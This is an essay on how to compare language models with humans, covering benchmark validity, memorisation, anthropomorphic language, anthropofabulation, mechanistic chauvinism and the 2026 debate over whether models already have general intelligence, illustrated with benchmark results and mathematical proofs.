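The evidence is more mixed in law. A research head at Harvey says that GPT-6 Astra approaches legal work like a sharp lawyer and points out unsupported assumptions, but Harvey sells AI tools to law firms and so has an interest in saying this. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) considers the model's score on office tasks too low for lawyers to leave it unattended, but argues that it could already be very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision.

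In computer security, a high benchmark score carried over only partly to newer problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months, and its score fell to 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, so the newer model stayed well ahead. The recent flaws may have been harder, but the perfect score was still a poor predictor of success on them. During the same test, GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

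## Anthropomorphism and anthropocentric bias

When people dispute comparisons between language models and humans, critics often say that taking a high score as proof of a human ability treats a computer program as a person. Defenders of the models often answer that the critics demand more of a program than they would of a person. Both charges can be fair, because people make both mistakes, sometimes about the same model.

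### From a test score to an ability

The charge of anthropomorphism can sound like a complaint about manners, but behind it is an argument about evidence:

1. A test score supports a claim about an ability only if certain assumptions about the test-taker are true.
2. Psychologists and examiners have checked these assumptions for people.
3. Language models differ from people in ways that can make the assumptions false.
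4. A model's score alone therefore does not show that it has the ability.

Examiners make assumptions about human candidates that are so obvious that nobody states them. One example, from Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), is that a candidate has not memorised thousands of books and large parts of the internet. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes a case where memorisation may have affected a model's score. The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 programming problems from Codeforces, a contest site. The model solved ten out of ten from before 2021, when its training text ended, and none out of ten from afterwards. A programmer who had solved the first ten would almost certainly have solved some of the others.

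The objection that an ability is nothing more than success at the tasks is right when the ability is as narrow as the test. If a program beats every grandmaster, it is better at chess, and nobody needs to assume anything about how it thinks. The objection is weaker when a test of 200 contract clauses is used to support a claim about reading contracts in general, because someone must then assume that a system that handles these clauses will handle the rest.

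Psychologists also haven't checked the assumptions for people as thoroughly as the argument implies. Heaven notes that exams don't always reflect students' abilities and that IQ tests measure a specific set of skills. Many AI benchmarks have never gone through such checks, so even a person's score on them may not show a general ability. Claims about people would therefore need more evidence too, which narrows the contrast between people and models but doesn't make a model's score better evidence of general ability.

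The premise most open to dispute is that models differ from people in ways that matter. They do differ, but whether a difference matters depends on the test. Memorised text is a good explanation of the Codeforces result, but a poor one of success on new puzzles that the psychologist Taylor Webb created to test GPT-3, or on forecasting questions about events that have not happened yet. To challenge a particular score, a critic therefore has to show how a difference between models and people affects that score.

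The conclusion is also modest. Whether the model has the ability remains an open question, and answering it takes more evidence, such as results on new or altered items. Heaven reports that some researchers want to stop giving human tests to machines altogether. The argument doesn't go that far, since a human test could be quite informative if it used new items and researchers checked how the model solved them.

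### Objections to words and objections to minds

Some researchers also object, less convincingly, to saying that a model "understands" a question or "hallucinates" a court case. A company can avoid such words and still conclude from a score of 83% that its model reads contracts as well as a lawyer. A programmer who says that a model "thinks" a file is missing may mean only that it will act as if the file were missing.

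Philosophers disagree about whether language models have any cognitive abilities at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why people so readily assume that they do. Before these models, fluent and fitting language came almost only from people, so it was good evidence of thought. The overview calls the habit of seeing a mind in text from a model "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, but adds that some psychological descriptions of machines may be accurate. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

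The argument about test scores doesn't depend on either position. Someone can accept all of its premises and still conclude, from evidence other than exam results, that models reason well.

### How often researchers write about models as if they were people

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common anthropomorphic language is in research papers. They used a score called AnthroScore, which hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks another language model, RoBERTa, which pronoun would fit the gap:

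A = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

For the sentence "The model understands the question", if RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.3, "she" 0.1 and "it" 0.2, then A is log 2, or about 0.7. A score above zero means the sentence reads more like one about a person than one about a thing. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
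|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |
| Papers on language technology, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The first row covers 158,847 papers and the last row covers 41,836. Among papers on language technology, those on interpretability (how models work internally), ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates. The exact levels for 2023 and 2024 are uncertain because the paper's chart of that trend stops at 30%.

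The measure also picks up some harmless writing. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "hallucinate" and "understand", but also "train" and "prompt", which are ordinary technical terms. An abstract that mentions its model more often also has more chances to be counted. If one sentence in ten about a model scores above zero, and sentences are independent, 27% of abstracts with three sentences about a model will count as anthropomorphic, compared with 47% of those with six. Some of the growth may therefore come from abstracts that mention models more often.

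Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words. They discuss five: that humanlike methods are best for training models, that models need human values to be safe, that testers should measure abilities in humanlike ways, that humanlike behaviour reflects humanlike intentions, and that using a model is like talking to a person. They collected other researchers' results on alternatives rather than testing any themselves. For example, models that read raw bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of tokens have shown promise in handling spelling errors and languages that the usual tokens fit badly. Other researchers have let models reason using internal numbers instead of writing out each step in English.

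The main alternative they describe for testing is to start from the fact that a model learned to predict text, and look for the mistakes this would cause. The shift-cipher experiments described earlier came from this approach.

These examples show that researchers can make progress without imitating people, but not that thinking of models as people has held the field back overall. Asking a model to reason step by step, as a pupil would on paper, was an anthropomorphic idea, and it led to large improvements on difficult problems. Ibrahim and Cheng accept this and recommend using both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic approaches.

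### Benchmarks named after abilities

The name of a test can bring anthropomorphic assumptions into a comparison. In 2024 *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", based on Stanford's AI Index. The accompanying chart showed systems close to or above the human level on benchmarks with labels such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. She calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" because it describes what the benchmark's makers hope it measures.

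In SQuAD, an early reading test, test-takers answer each question by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. A person who can read also notices when an author is being ironic, or when the last page contradicts the first. SQuAD tests neither skill, so a system could beat people at marking phrases and still be a much worse reader. A headline about such a result would be accurate if it named the test instead of claiming that the system reads better than people.

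The same caution applies to low scores, though critics rarely object to a benchmark's name when models score below people. A model that scores below people on a benchmark called "common sense" may lack common sense, or it may have trouble with the answer format or some other auxiliary demand.

### An inflated picture of people

Psychologists who study animals have argued about these biases for more than a century. In the 1890s C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. The rule guards against overestimating animals, but it does not prevent an error that Buckner described in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) and named anthropofabulation. This error combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform.

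Critics may compare a model with an ideal reasoner whom they mistake for an ordinary person. In the grammar study by Dentella and colleagues, people judged nested clauses correctly only 47.1% of the time, so a critic who says that a model doesn't understand grammar because it fails on deeply nested sentences is wrong to assume that people succeed. The "human" score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 also overstates how well ordinary people do, since they solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted.

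*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies this criticism to neural networks, and observes that researchers examine the machine's performance sceptically but rarely ask how the human performance was chosen and scored. The early baselines described above support this observation, although using poorly paid crowd-workers may also have made people look less capable than they are.

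Anthropofabulation, the tendency to exaggerate what people can do when comparing them with models, is a reason to collect human results. Sometimes those results show that a critic of the models was not exaggerating. Cui and colleagues compared models with thousands of mathematics students and found that the students were much more likely than the models to know the prerequisites of the questions they got right.

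Van Duijn and colleagues compare anthropocentric bias with "anthropodenial", primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing an ability in another species because it doesn't look like the human version.

### Solving the same task in a different way

Even when a model matches or beats people, a critic may treat any substantial difference between the model's method and the human one as evidence that the model's solution isn't general. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism.

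Their example is a model that has learned a general method for adding numbers, but not the one people use. For instance, it might estimate the size of the answer while separately working out the last digit. For 36 + 59, it would estimate that the answer is in the nineties, find that the last digit is 5, and answer 95. If this method works for numbers of any length, there is no good reason to deny that the model can add.

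A large network could memorise the sums of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. It might then score 100% on three-digit sums and fail completely on four-digit ones. This method is a problem whether or not people use it, because it doesn't extend to new cases, and a person who had memorised the sums would have the same weakness.

The case of Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, shows when an unusual method does count against an ability. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and many experts believed he could calculate. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on Mitchell's lecture at a 2025 AI conference, recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's expressions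 to know when to stop. It was fair to deny that Hans could do arithmetic, since his method stopped working when nobody present knew the answer.

Critics of a model's method should therefore be able to name new tasks on which the model will fail. Some of Mitchell's own results are harder to judge by this standard. Her group gave people, o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles, and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models' grids were correct, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, a gap that accuracy alone would not have shown.

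Some of the other rules were wrong, which is good evidence of luck or a shortcut. Others fit every example in the puzzle but weren't the rule its author had in mind. Counting these against a model comes close to mechanistic chauvinism unless they fail on further puzzles. A model's stated rule also may not be the one that produced its grid.

Linguists have a version of this dispute. Many followers of Noam Chomsky say that language models lack real knowledge of syntax, however good their grammar is, because they are statistical systems for predicting words. Millière and Rathkopf reply that this argument makes the models incompetent by definition. They cite evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences internally, even if the models don't compute it the way formal theories propose.

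One argument for using the human mind as the standard for judging models is that people are the only certain example of thinking with language, and that models learn from text people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with the human case, but they object to turning its features into requirements. If competence by definition needed a biological brain, for example, no experiment could show that a model had it. They expect researchers to revise their list of abilities as they learn how models work, and perhaps to end up with categories that describe machines better than the human ones do.

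### The case that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues take the charge of anthropocentric bias further than anyone mentioned so far, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, by which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

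Chen and colleagues reject demands for perfect reliability or mastery of every field, since no person meets them. According to Johnson, writing for their university, they ask for evidence at three levels. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people who had to pick out the human in a text conversation chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they chose real people. The second requires expert results, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the first two levels, and that few people meet the third.

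Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the point that we judge other people's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. The argument's central step is that, in fairness, evidence that is enough for a person should be enough for a machine. Its proponents add that models have done more than we ask of most people.

They answer common objections in the same way. Models make things up, but people have false memories. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took one year.

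The reply about chess is the weakest of these. It works for a finished skill, since nobody asks how long a player trained. But if general intelligence includes coping with new situations, then learning speed is part of it, and the player who needed one year has shown more general intelligence. The reply about bodies also fits badly with Chen and colleagues' definition. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve movement.

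### Whether people and models are comparable black boxes

Critics mostly attacked the step about fairness. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, raised an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A program with an enormous table listing a sensible reply to every possible message could converse perfectly by looking up its replies, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

The table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this, and says the example only has to show that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. It does show that, but it is weak evidence about real models, which are much too small to contain such a table and must work out most of their replies in some other way. Maudlin adds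 that language models prove an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to establish.

Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper who sees an apple in a grocery store can reasonably conclude that it grew on a tree. If she learns that a factory has been supplying convincing imitations, she needs to look more closely, even though the apple looks the same. Maudlin thinks that knowing engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is the same kind of evidence, and that using it isn't bias. The argument about test scores relies on the same point, that we credit people with intelligence on little evidence because we already know so much about them.

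Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, says that Chen and colleagues judge people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, and "intelligence" is our name for what it does. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci considers this enough to explain their behaviour without adding intelligence. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

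The difference in origin is real, but the conclusion is too strong. We can know that a network predicts tokens without knowing how it does so, just as we can know that a pupil must write down the sum of two numbers without knowing whether she calculated or copied it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, similarly says that we don't understand why these systems succeed.

No physical system could pass Vannacci's test. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour through the activity of brain cells, that explanation would be sufficient too. Nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent, because a complete account of a mechanism can also explain how intelligence works.

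Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (the longer version of another reply in *Nature*) that very different processes can produce the same outputs. Pigeons, for example, have learned to sort photographs by whether they show people, even photographs they had never seen, but few would say that the pigeons had shown flexible reasoning.

Their best evidence is an experiment on news sources. Language models often rated a source's reliability as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. Criticising models on this basis avoids mechanistic chauvinism, because the difference in process leads to a difference in behaviour that anyone can test. However, developers can overcome the criticism by training models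 to express doubt at the right times, so it is weaker evidence about what language models can ever do.

### A system that proves theorems and struggles with simple games

Mitchell describes models' abilities as "jagged", with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. She cites a problem from a study by Apple researchers in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 because size doesn't matter, but the models in the study did much worse when problems included such irrelevant details. That evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models have since passed the human baseline on SimpleBench's trick questions, so puzzles like this one are no longer a reliable example of what models can't do.

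In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In March, however, the best public models had scored at most 0.5% on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup. Nobody has published the internal model's results on the games, but it and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same company at about the same time.

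The critics are right to question one inference from people to models. A person who can settle a famous geometry problem can almost certainly learn a simple game, so a reader might have expected the same of the model, but the public models of that spring did not support this expectation.

Critics have a weaker case if they discount the mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before these results, said that models had solved isolated Erdős problems by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. Obscurity can't explain the results on the unit distance conjecture, which was famous, or the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's model Claude settled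 the invariant subspace problem in December 2026, and computer proof checkers confirmed the argument. Models may well have recombined known techniques in these proofs, but mathematicians do that too. To treat it as a sign of missing ability, a critic would have to show that people who solve such problems do something else.

The games also show how comparisons can overstate human ability, since people completed fewer than half of their plays of the public games. They were still far ahead of the models that spring, but the gap was smaller than "people can do this and models can't" suggests. Part of the gap came from the test conditions, because models scored much higher when their software kept their earlier reasoning. Within eight months, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% even without that help, so the earlier low scores were not proof of a permanent limit.

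Knowing when to say "I don't know" is a better example of a current weakness. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, although the model's predecessor had helped prove new results about prime numbers. Most people would find it easy to admit that they had forgotten a date, but this is an impression that could be tested by giving people the same questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%, so not all language models share the weakness.

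Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems will probably combine superhuman results with mistakes that few people would make. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Because there is no correct way to weigh all possible goals against one another, they think any single scale from "below human" to "above human" is arbitrary. In their view, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it, and an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability.

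Both camps already largely accept this. Chen and colleagues say no single test is definitive, which is close to Mitchell's point about benchmark names. Neither side thinks models work as people do. Chen and colleagues call the machines Turing imagined "more alien" than anyone expected, and Mitchell says that whatever models of the world these systems have are not like ours. Millière and Rathkopf want experiments that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and Mitchell likewise wants researchers to ask how a model reached its answers.

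They still disagree about what good results on many tests show. Chen and colleagues think that success across enough fields shows general intelligence, as it would in a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that even many benchmarks can't show how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. They disagree partly about the definition of general intelligence, which no test can settle. The rest of the disagreement is about how models will perform on tasks that nobody prepared them for, and each side can make testable predictions about that.
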